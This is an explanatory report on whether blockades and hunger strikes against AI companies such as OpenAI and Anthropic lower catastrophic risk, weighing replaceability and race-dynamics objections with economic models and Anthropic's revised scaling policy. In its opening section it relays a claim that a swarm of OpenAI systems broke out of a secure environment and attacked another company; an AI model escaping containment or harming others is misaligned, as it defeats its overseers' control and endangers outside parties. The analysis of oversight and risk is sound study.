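# Would Obstructing One AI Company Reduce Risk? Race Dynamics and Replaceability as Objections to Disruptive Protest

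## The companies, the protests and the two objections

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some people believe those models could lead to a catastrophe, including human extinction, and since 2024 a few of these people have blocked the doors of individual companies in San Francisco. Even if the risk is real, a blockade may not lower it. Two common objections to these protests are based on what the blocked company's rivals would do.

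### Who builds the models, and what the protesters fear

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable in existence. The leading ones in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind). Meta and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX compete with them. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. They release many of their systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

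Connor Leahy, who directs the US branch of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on AI risk, explained the fear for a general audience in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Engineers do not write a modern AI model line by line. They run a training process over huge amounts of data, which produces billions of numbers that together generate useful behaviour, though nobody can yet explain in much detail why. Leahy says the companies' stated aim is superintelligence, meaning systems that act on their own and outperform people and whole organisations at everything from commerce to military strategy. Because such a system is software, its owner could copy it millions of times. Leahy doubts that anyone could control the result. There might also be little time, because an AI as good at building AI as the best human engineers could build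 its own successor, which could build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. As a sign of what may come, Leahy pointed to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's own systems broke out of a secure environment and attacked another company, causing little damage.

The heads of the companies have publicly expressed a version of this worry. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported that Anthropic, as it prepared to go public in 2026, warned investors that advanced AI without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

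Estimates of the danger vary widely. The protesters often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20%, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. In an October 2024 press release, protesters put it above 99%, arguing that nobody can prove a system smarter than people will stay safe forever. One reader replied that only a fringe minority believes that figure, even among people who worry about AI. Both objections grant that the danger is real, so the exact figure matters less for judging the blockades than one might expect.

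### What obstruction has consisted of

In this report, obstruction means nonviolent action intended to physically hinder a company's work, such as blocking its doors. Many AI protests don't involve obstruction. For example, PauseAI US, which also campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, assigns a volunteer at its demonstrations to make sure nobody blocks the sidewalk.

The group best known for blockades is Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. It wants a permanent international ban on AI development. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post that combines the group's press release with an organiser's comments, describes its plan for a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's Florida Street office on 21 October 2024. The protesters planned to return to the gate after each arrest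 until a court held them in custody, and then to plead the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

According to the press release, a small group could "very easily" stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than humans, by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser, however, thought a small group could only cause trouble for OpenAI and draw public attention, and that stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict the data, labour, uses and hardware it depends on. Reichstadter later described the months from October 2024 to February 2025 as a single campaign of blocking OpenAI's doors.

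### The blockade of 22 February 2025

The best-documented blockade took place at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street in San Francisco. KQED reported that Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors, and that Reichstadter then ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. He sat down in front of it with others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years.

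The account of what happened next comes mainly from the prosecution, in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. OpenAI called 911 and asked to have the protesters removed. Police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them. The chains were cut to free the door.

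The offer of the sidewalk shows how narrow the legal restriction was. The police asked only for an end to the obstruction, and the protesters could have kept their signs, bullhorn and audience.

There was little to hinder, though, because it was a Saturday and OpenAI's offices were closed. The defendants later readily admitted that they had prevented business operations, but the chain can hardly have delayed any AI research that day. So the dispute over whether OpenAI's rivals would fill the gap is about a much more effective blockade, or many of them.

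Prosecutors brought misdemeanour charges against Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. Kirchner missed a court hearing in November 2025 and parted from Stop AI around the same time, after the group accused him of assaulting a fellow member. Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. She had planned to argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), and faced up to a year in jail. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts: unlawful assembly, refusal to disperse at a riot, interference with a business, and trespass with intent to interfere with a business.

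Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail but would serve only seven, from 14 August 2026, because each day inside earned two days of credit. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she also owed fines and fees, which she would settle with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to challenge the stay-away order and said the judge had dismissed the business-interference count on First Amendment grounds. But Democracy Now!, which spoke to Kaufmyn in jail, listed that count among those she was serving time for, so the lawyer's account may need checking against the court record.

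The same broadcast reported that she was believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting the development of AI. That can be true only if "imprisoned" means serving a sentence after conviction, because Reichstadter had already been in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

### Other blockades, and the hunger strikes

Obstruction has since spread to OpenAI's Washington office and Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. In August 2026 students occupied the Washington office for two hours before police removed about 13 of them, according to Wilkins's *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026). On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. A police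 lieutenant told Pho that the four would be ticketed, given a court date and released. Some of the crowd wanted Anthropic and other AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September, also demonstrated.

Reichstadter also began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risks of AI and call for an end to its development. He stopped after 30 days without a response because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Two men fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices during the same month. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, stopped on medical advice after fainting, while the other, Denys Sheremet, planned to continue, according to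 The San Francisco Standard (2025). Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026.

A hunger strike is an appeal. Reichstadter's fast did not prevent anyone at Anthropic from working, so it could change what the company did only by changing somebody's mind. midian182's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* quotes part of his public message, which called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop. A blockade is meant to hinder people whether or not they agree. In practice it is usually an appeal as well, and Reichstadter has said that the door-blocking won attention around the world. But a protest can have one effect without the other, and an argument against one may not apply to the other. However, if a fast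 did persuade a company to stop, its rivals would be in the same position as if a blockade had forced it to.

### The two objections

Suppose a town has three liquor stores, and a group that wants less drinking blocks the door of one on a Saturday night. The owner loses an evening's sales, but whether the town drinks any less depends on the other two stores. If they are open, well stocked and nearby, most customers will go there and the town will drink nearly as much as before. If they are far away or short of stock, some people will go home without buying anything.

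An act's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with the act and what would have happened without it. In the town, the effect on the owner is large, but the effect on drinking may be tiny because of replaceability. For AI, replaceability is the degree to which others would do the work that a blocked company leaves undone.

AI companies have a further reason to fill a gap left by a rival, because each fears finishing behind the others. Testifying in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman over OpenAI's origins, Russell said that "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage" and that its lead would grow, SecurityWeek reported. Race dynamics are the pressure this puts on each developer to go faster or take less care because others might get ahead. The protesters describe the situation in much the same way, and Reichstadter calls it a "suicide race".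 Their critics share this premise but draw a different conclusion about obstructing one company.

The conclusion comes in two versions:

- **The replaceability objection:** rivals, including foreign ones, would carry on and do whatever the blocked company left undone, so obstructing it has no effect on the risk.
- **The transfer objection:** slowing a careful company hands the lead to a less careful one, so obstructing it makes the risk worse.

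The two objections rest on different facts, though people often treat them as one. In the town, the replaceability objection depends on how many customers walk to another store, while the transfer objection depends on how the stores differ. If the blocked store was the only one that checked customers' ages, the town's stores could sell the same number of bottles that evening but more of them to sixteen-year-olds.

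Either objection can fail while the other holds. If rivals cannot make up any of the blocked company's work and continue at their own pace, the field as a whole slows down and the replaceability objection fails. But a careful leader that loses three months may still lose first place to a less careful company. If all the companies are equally careful, it makes no difference to safety which one is ahead, so the transfer objection fails. But the blockade would still be pointless if the others did all the missing work.

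At full strength, the two objections cannot both be true of the same blockade, since under the replaceability objection it has no effect and under the race dynamics objection it does harm. If rivals replaced the blocked company perfectly, with the same models on the same dates and the same care, there would be no gap for a worse company to exploit. The objections are compatible only if equally powerful models arrive just as soon but from a developer that tests them less. In that case the replaceability objection holds for the pace of AI but not for the risk, which rises. A critic who raises both objections presumably has something like this in mind. It is a more specific claim than either objection alone, because it requires rivals who are fully able to do the work but less careful.

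The choice of target matters far more to the transfer objection than to the replaceability objection. If rivals would make up all the lost work, it makes no difference whether protesters block OpenAI or Anthropic. The transfer objection, however, has force only if the blocked company is more careful than whichever rival would overtake it. Anthropic, whose doors protesters blocked in November 2026, has long justified its place at the frontier by pointing to less careful rivals.

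## The case that stopping one company changes nothing

Some of the people who most want to stop AI believe that rivals would carry on if one company were stopped, even though the claim sounds like an industry excuse. Officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have made a version of it about China.

### Opponents of AI who make the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want a halt coordinated across the whole world. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the book's online supplement, they consider what would happen if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI. They expect that the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. If OpenAI did close, they write, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta,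 DeepSeek "or some other company or nation, would destroy the world in its stead". Yudkowsky and Soares were advising policymakers and had a voluntary closure in mind, but their reasoning applies equally to a company that protesters force to close, because it depends only on what the rivals would do.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the reasons in more detail. The essay responds to a Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's house and mainly argues that violence would not help, but it extends the argument to anything that impedes a single executive, researcher or company. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders ended all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips that company would have ordered, because Nvidia,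 the leading maker, already has more demand than it can supply. If the person about to make the next discovery never made it, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

Yudkowsky thinks that shutting down 5% of research on superintelligence would leave humanity "100% dead after slightly more time". He contrasts this with campaigning against coal-fired power stations, where each station prevented keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, so a small success does a small amount of good. (Even there, other stations may burn more coal to meet the same demand.) His objection is stronger than a claim that stopping one company has no effect, because it holds even if a blockade causes some delay. A supporter of blockades has to show both that the delay is long enough to matter and that somebody would use it to change the outcome.

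### Where the reasoning comes from

Philosophers developed the idea of replaceability to think about jobs. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, who is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory and learns that a more zealous person will take it if he refuses. Williams thought George's integrity still gave him a strong reason to refuse. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) built a general argument on the fact that someone else would take the job. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next-best candidate would have saved nine, the worker saves only one extra life a week by taking the job.

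The same subtraction applies to harm. An engineer who turns down a job at a petrochemical company does not reduce its emissions if an equally productive engineer takes the job instead. MacAskill restricts his argument to competitive careers because it depends on other applicants being available.

According to Yudkowsky, AI researchers now say that giving up their salaries would achieve little because others would take their places, and he agrees. The objection to blockades rests on the same premise as this excuse. Anyone who thinks an OpenAI researcher's work makes a real difference to the pace of AI cannot consistently say that stopping hundreds of such researchers would make none.

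80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had promoted the replaceability argument, later retreated from it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for sometimes suggesting that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using this to partly defend harmful jobs. The argument shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, and the article stresses that nobody knows how much smaller. An employer may find no suitable substitute and leave the post empty, or the substitute may be much worse than the first choice. The person who would have taken the job also does something else instead, which has its own effects.

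Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this last complication the "Iteration Effect": every replacement leaves another place to fill, so a proper estimate has to follow the whole chain. Similarly, a rival company that takes on a blocked company's work needs chips and people, and it may have to take them from something else. Frontier research recovers what it lost if they come from an advertising product, but not if they come from another frontier project.

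80,000 Hours later applied its doubts to AI in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) and wrote that the replaceability argument "isn't that strong". High salaries and fast hiring suggested that these companies were short of talent, and if so, an extra worker would increase the amount of work done. This is evidence that individual workers are not completely replaceable, but it is weak evidence about whole companies.

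Blocking a company also differs from refusing a job. Somebody else can take a refused job, but rivals can take over only the resources that a blocked company loses. The company still has its staff, chips and money during a blockade, and will use them again when the protesters leave.

### What rivals can take over, and how fast

Customers can leave within days. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users, a fairly tech-savvy group, and found that 82.4% used at least two AI assistants, so most could switch as soon as one stopped working. Businesses have more to move, such as stored conversations and software built around a particular model, but they sometimes switch too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a startup, Lindy, that reportedly shifted all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

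If one company were stopped, its customers might not all move to a rival. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, its use soon exceeded that of the other models studied, with no visible fall in theirs. Some people apparently use a model for things they would not otherwise have done with AI, and they might stop if they lost access to it.

Researchers can move to a rival company within weeks. *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta hired eight OpenAI researchers in two weeks in 2025. But OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Meta had tried and failed to recruit many others, including half of his direct reports, according to Fortune (2025). A researcher has little reason to resign over ten days without access to the office, but would have strong reason to leave if the company closed for good.

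Investors can redirect money in days if they hold traded shares, or in months if they negotiate private deals. Rivals may not gain much from it at first. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

Computing capacity takes the longest to replace. A rival can pick up a cancelled chip order quickly, but it needs a building and a power supply before it can use the chips. At the sites Epoch AI had tracked, builders took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from starting construction to having one gigawatt of power, about enough for a mid-sized city. Oracle owns the huge data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, and Amazon owns the one that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle. If either developer failed permanently, the owner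 could presumably lease the site to another company, which would be faster than building a new one. Neither owner would do that over a week-long blockade.

The timing of new ideas is harder to predict. Yudkowsky's guess of a few months assumes that many people are looking for the same kinds of discovery, which seems right for companies at about the same level. But a company well behind the leader may get many of its ideas from the leader, and would lose that source if the leader stopped.

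So how much rivals could replace the stopped company depends heavily on how long the stoppage lasts. In ten days they could gain customers but hardly any researchers or chips, while over several years they could gain nearly everything.

### How much delay a stoppage produces

A simple formula puts these considerations together. Let r, the replacement rate, be the share of a blocked company's lost contribution to progress that rivals make up. Then:

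**delay to the field = length of stoppage × company's share of frontier progress × (1 − r)**

Suppose protesters completely stop a company for 10 days, the company normally accounts for 30% of frontier progress, and r is 0.8. These figures are illustrative. The field loses 10 × 0.3 = 3 days of progress, and rivals make up 80% of that, leaving a delay of 0.6 days, or about 14 hours. To delay the field by 30 days on the same assumptions, protesters would have to stop the company for 500 days.

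Staff and chips move slowly, so an r of 0.8 is probably too high for a ten-day stoppage. If r were 0, meaning that rivals carried on exactly as before, the delay would be the full 3 days. For a 500-day stoppage, 0.8 could easily be too low. Protesters therefore face a trade-off, since stoppages long enough to matter also give rivals time to fill the gap.

The replacement rate can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If r is above 1, rivals speed up by more than the blocked company lost, perhaps because they see a chance to take the lead. With r at 1.2, the ten-day stoppage would bring the field forward by 0.6 days. If r is below 0, rivals slow down because they have one fewer competitor to fear. With r at −0.5, the delay would be 4.5 days, more than the blocked company's lost contribution.

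In one economic model, either reaction is possible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce the share of computing they devote to research from 50% to 35%, so r is below 0. With one competitor nearly out of the race, each of the others is more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. But if the prize is small compared with what the labs keep whether or not they win, a modest slowdown by one lab makes the others speed up, so r is above 0, though not necessarily above 1.

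Gan's numbers are for a scenario in which the slow lab commits to a lasting policy. Rivals would hardly change their research plans because protesters blocked a lab's doors for ten days. Estimates of r for real companies have to come from cases in which somebody actually stopped or slowed one, and there were several in 2026.

The formula also assumes that every company's work adds to shared progress. This can be misleading if what matters is when the first company builds superintelligence. Stopping a company that would have come second doesn't change that date, while stopping the leader for ten days delays it by the full ten days unless a rival was less than ten days behind. If the closest rival keeps up its pace, even closing the leader permanently can't delay the date by more than the gap between them. Supporters of blockades may find this the hardest version of the objection to answer,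 because a longer or better-organised blockade wouldn't overcome it.

However, if the runner-up has been copying the leader, it may take longer to catch up than the gap suggests. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a follower that is six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up when the leader halts. At the start, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge, but it has less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81% to fit them. The example therefore shows how a rival that relies on copying could slow down, but it doesn't measure how much any real rival copies.

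Cutting research also causes a less than proportional delay, even if no rival reacts. Yudkowsky points out that removing 5% of research would add less than 5% to the time needed, because researchers working in parallel do not speed things up in proportion to their number. In Gan's racing model, halving a lab's research stretches an 18-month project to 22.1 months, rather than the 36 months it would take if progress were strictly proportional to research.

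The other effect is that a stopped company can later make up much of the lost time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so the lab works faster when it resumes. If research capacity doubles every year, as Gan assumes, the work a lab has done by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, or about 1.83 at month 18. A lab that starts 12 months late does the same amount of work by about month 23, a delay of only five months.

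### Office doors and data centres

All of this assumes that protesters can stop the company. Blocking an office door mostly keeps people out of a building, and the computers that train the models are somewhere else. The largest AI data centres on Epoch AI's list include SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the sites in New Carlisle and Abilene, all far from the San Francisco offices that protesters have blocked. A training run in Abilene can continue while somebody chains a door on Third Street, and so can the service that customers pay for. If both continue, customers have no reason to switch to a rival, and there is no lost output for rivals to replace.

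Employees who lost access to the office would still miss meetings, and some work may need equipment or security that they don't have at home. But frontier companies can tolerate these interruptions. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI gave its entire staff a week off in the summer of 2025, whereas the students who occupied its Washington office in 2026 held it for two hours.

If blocking the office cut a company's research output by a tenth, a ten-day blockade would amount to one lost day. With the illustrative 30% share and r of 0.8, the field would lose about an hour and a half. Even with no replacement, it would lose only about seven hours. Blocking an office does not stop the data centre, and for blockades like those so far, this is a more basic problem than anything rivals might do.

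Stop AI's 2024 press release proposed barricading data centres as well as offices. That would bring protesters closer to the computing, but Epoch AI tracks 99 large sites, with the biggest clusters in Texas, Ohio and Virginia. Protesters at a gate could delay construction crews and deliveries of new chips, but the chips already inside would keep running as long as they had power and cooling.

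## The case that stopping a careful company makes things worse

Anthropic has used the reasoning behind the transfer objection to explain why it no longer promises to stop on its own.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Since 2023 Anthropic has had a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2 (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under that version, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to become more capable than the safeguards allowed for.

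Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards, such as filters that stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. But protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, which the old policy would have required for more capable models, is now only a recommendation to the industry.

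The old promise was weaker than it sounded. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They say Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

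Anthropic's main justification for continuing to develop AI is a "collective action problem". By its account, everyone might be safer if all developers held back, but one that holds back alone may achieve nothing or do harm, because the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and that the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, Futurism reported.

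Anthropic admits in the policy's next sentence that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps both the argument and the admission. The argument is therefore a forecast, and Anthropic gives no example of a reckless developer overtaking a careful one that had paused. Its reasoning also doesn't fully support the line about the weakest protections. When a leader pauses, the next company takes the lead, and that company could have the second-best protections in the industry.

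When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the change besides competition. It said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. This problem would have arisen even if Anthropic had no rivals. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone.

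Anthropic returned to the subject in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement. They would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and they expect Anthropic would pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They write that one lab could pause alone immediately, but "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. They also warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

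The June passage is milder than the February one. Favaro and Clark say that a unilateral pause "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one, which leaves open that it would accomplish something. They do not say which company they expect to take the lead, or whether it would be less careful.

### From a chosen pause to a blockade

Both documents are about a company that chooses to stop, so anyone who uses them to argue against a blockade has to add at least two premises.

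This objection assumes, among other things, that a blockade would slow the company enough for it to lose its place in the race. No protest so far has come close to doing that, so for now the objection applies only to a more disruptive campaign than anyone has managed.

The other premise is that the blocked company is more careful than the one that overtakes it. This is easier to believe of a company that pauses voluntarily, since it has given up revenue for safety and its rivals have not. A blockade provides no such evidence, because protesters may choose a company for its fame or because its office is easy to reach.

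In some ways a blockade would be worse than a voluntary pause of the same length. A company that paused by choice could keep its safety researchers at work and give them the computers it was no longer using for training. A blockade would keep those researchers out along with everyone else. The company could also end a voluntary pause if it saw a reckless rival catching up, but it couldn't call off a blockade.

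A voluntary pause might also influence other people in a way that a blockade could not. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider problem. A blockade shows how seriously the protesters take the risks, but not what the company believes.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

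The idea that competition reduces caution is older than any of these companies' policies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it mathematically as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

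A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team would gain by changing only its own.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one chooses

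**s = μ / (e × n)**

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity brings these figures down to zero and 60%. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more to the result and a team gains less by cutting corners.

The teams are safest when they know least. If they all know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ and e at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Extra teams increase the risk here too. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if μ is high enough, because only weak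 teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The version in which every team knows the others' capabilities applies most directly to blockades. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.7 ahead of the second team. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, which leaves a 30% chance of disaster. If protesters reduce the leader's capability by 0.3 before it makes that choice, the same team still wins, but its lead shrinks to 0.4 and the chance of disaster doubles to 60%. Slowing a leader can therefore do harm even if no rival overtakes it, because the leader drops precautions to stay in front.

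Slowing the second team has the opposite effect because it lengthens the lead. The effect of closing a particular team follows from Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, though they do not discuss it. With three teams, and μ and e both set to 1, the average chance of disaster is 75%. Closing the second team before the others choose their safety levels reduces it to 50%. Closing the leader leaves it at 75%, because the new leader's average lead over the next team is as large as the old leader's was.

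In the model, all the teams have the same values and the same enmity toward each other, and a team is careful only when it is far enough ahead. The model therefore gives a reason not to slow whichever company is leading, even one with a poor reputation, but no reason to protect a company for its safety culture.

Armstrong and colleagues list several omissions from their model, including varying levels of enmity between teams, uncertain information about capabilities, and a race that unfolds gradually. The model also leaves out any benefit from delay, since nobody learns to make AI safer by waiting and no government steps in. Nor can the losing teams cause disasters. These omissions matter a great deal to supporters of blockades, who presumably hope that somebody will use the extra time.

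### What a transfer of the lead does to the risk

Real companies that are equally far ahead may still differ in how careful they are. Suppose company A has a 0.4 probability of building superintelligence first, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Company B has a 0.6 probability of being first, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 15%, or 13%.

Suppose protesters slow A, and this shifts five percentage points of the probability of being first from A to B. The total becomes 0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 15%, or 13.25%. If they slow B instead and the five points shift to A, the total is 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 15%, or 12.75%.

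| What protesters do | Probability that A is first | Probability that B is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.60 | 13% |
| Slow A | 0.35 | 0.65 | 13.25% |
| Slow B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 12.75% |
| Close A permanently | 0 | 1 | 15% |
| Close B permanently | 1 | 0 | 10% |

The change in risk equals the probability that shifts from one company to the other multiplied by the difference between their risks, here 0.05 × 5 percentage points, or a quarter of a point. Whether risk rises or falls depends on which company loses ground. The objection therefore applies only to slowing A, the more careful company. Someone who opposes slowing A on these grounds must also accept that slowing B would reduce the risk by the same amount.

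With more than two companies, B may be able to use the objection as well. If a company C had a 20% chance of catastrophe, and slowing B helped C more than A, the risk could go up. The effect depends on which companies gain the chance of winning that B loses. Only the least careful company in the race can never use the objection, because it has no worse competitor.

The example also assumes that both companies stay as careful as before, and that assumption may matter more than the transfer. If A rushed to recover its position and its chance of catastrophe rose from 10% to 12%, the total after the blockade would be 13.95%. If instead B felt less pressure with A out of the way and its chance fell from 15% to 14%, the total would be 12.6%, lower than without the blockade. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some idea of how a leader might react when its lead shrinks, but we can't use a model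 to estimate how large these reactions would be in real companies.

### Who counts as the careful company

Almost any company can say that it is the careful one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), worries that "you should see one of the other guys" will become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead, however dangerous that is. Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes the related point that a company that has decided the race is better with it in can never decide to leave.

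This is a problem even if the companies are telling the truth, because every company except the least careful can name a less careful one. If they all keep racing for that reason, the race will have many teams, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with many teams is more dangerous than a race with few. A careful company that joins has to improve the outcome by enough to make up for the competition it adds.

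Mowshowitz also thinks the new policy gives up more than Anthropic's reasoning requires. Under the old escape clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a careless rival was reaching the danger threshold. Now, on Mowshowitz's reading, it is willing to reach the threshold first. That complaint seems fair for a close race, where Anthropic could be slightly ahead and still decline to wait. In version 3.0, however, Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a significant lead.

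Other critics point to Anthropic's financial incentives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June essay appeared days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Anthropic could profit from its argument and still be right, but it would have a financial reason to call itself the careful company whether or not it was, so its claim is weak evidence that it is careful.

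Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause. In the comments, he says he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation. He had earlier warned that responsible companies might keep their promises while irresponsible ones rushed ahead, and had therefore recommended escape clauses. Oliver Habryka, one of the sharpest critics, agrees that Karnofsky had been consistent about this, but says other Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment.

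Karnofsky also argues that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement, because staff were under pressure to conclude that a model was safe if declaring it dangerous could force the company to stop. He doubts that stopping would have alarmed governments into acting, since Anthropic could not yet have proved that the danger was high. He also thinks some companies close behind would have treated a pause as an opportunity. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic likewise states in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

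Karnofsky's colleague Evan Hubinger says the original plan depended on regulation that is now extremely unlikely. Drake Thomas, another colleague, calls the new policy an improvement, but Mowshowitz reports that he admits to something like grief for the first version. Thomas also says that employees who presented that version's commitments as ironclad, himself included, showed poor judgement.

These are reasonable answers to the charge that Anthropic should have kept an unworkable promise. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to agree that admitting the constraint was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, since Anthropic itself believes one company cannot solve the problem alone.

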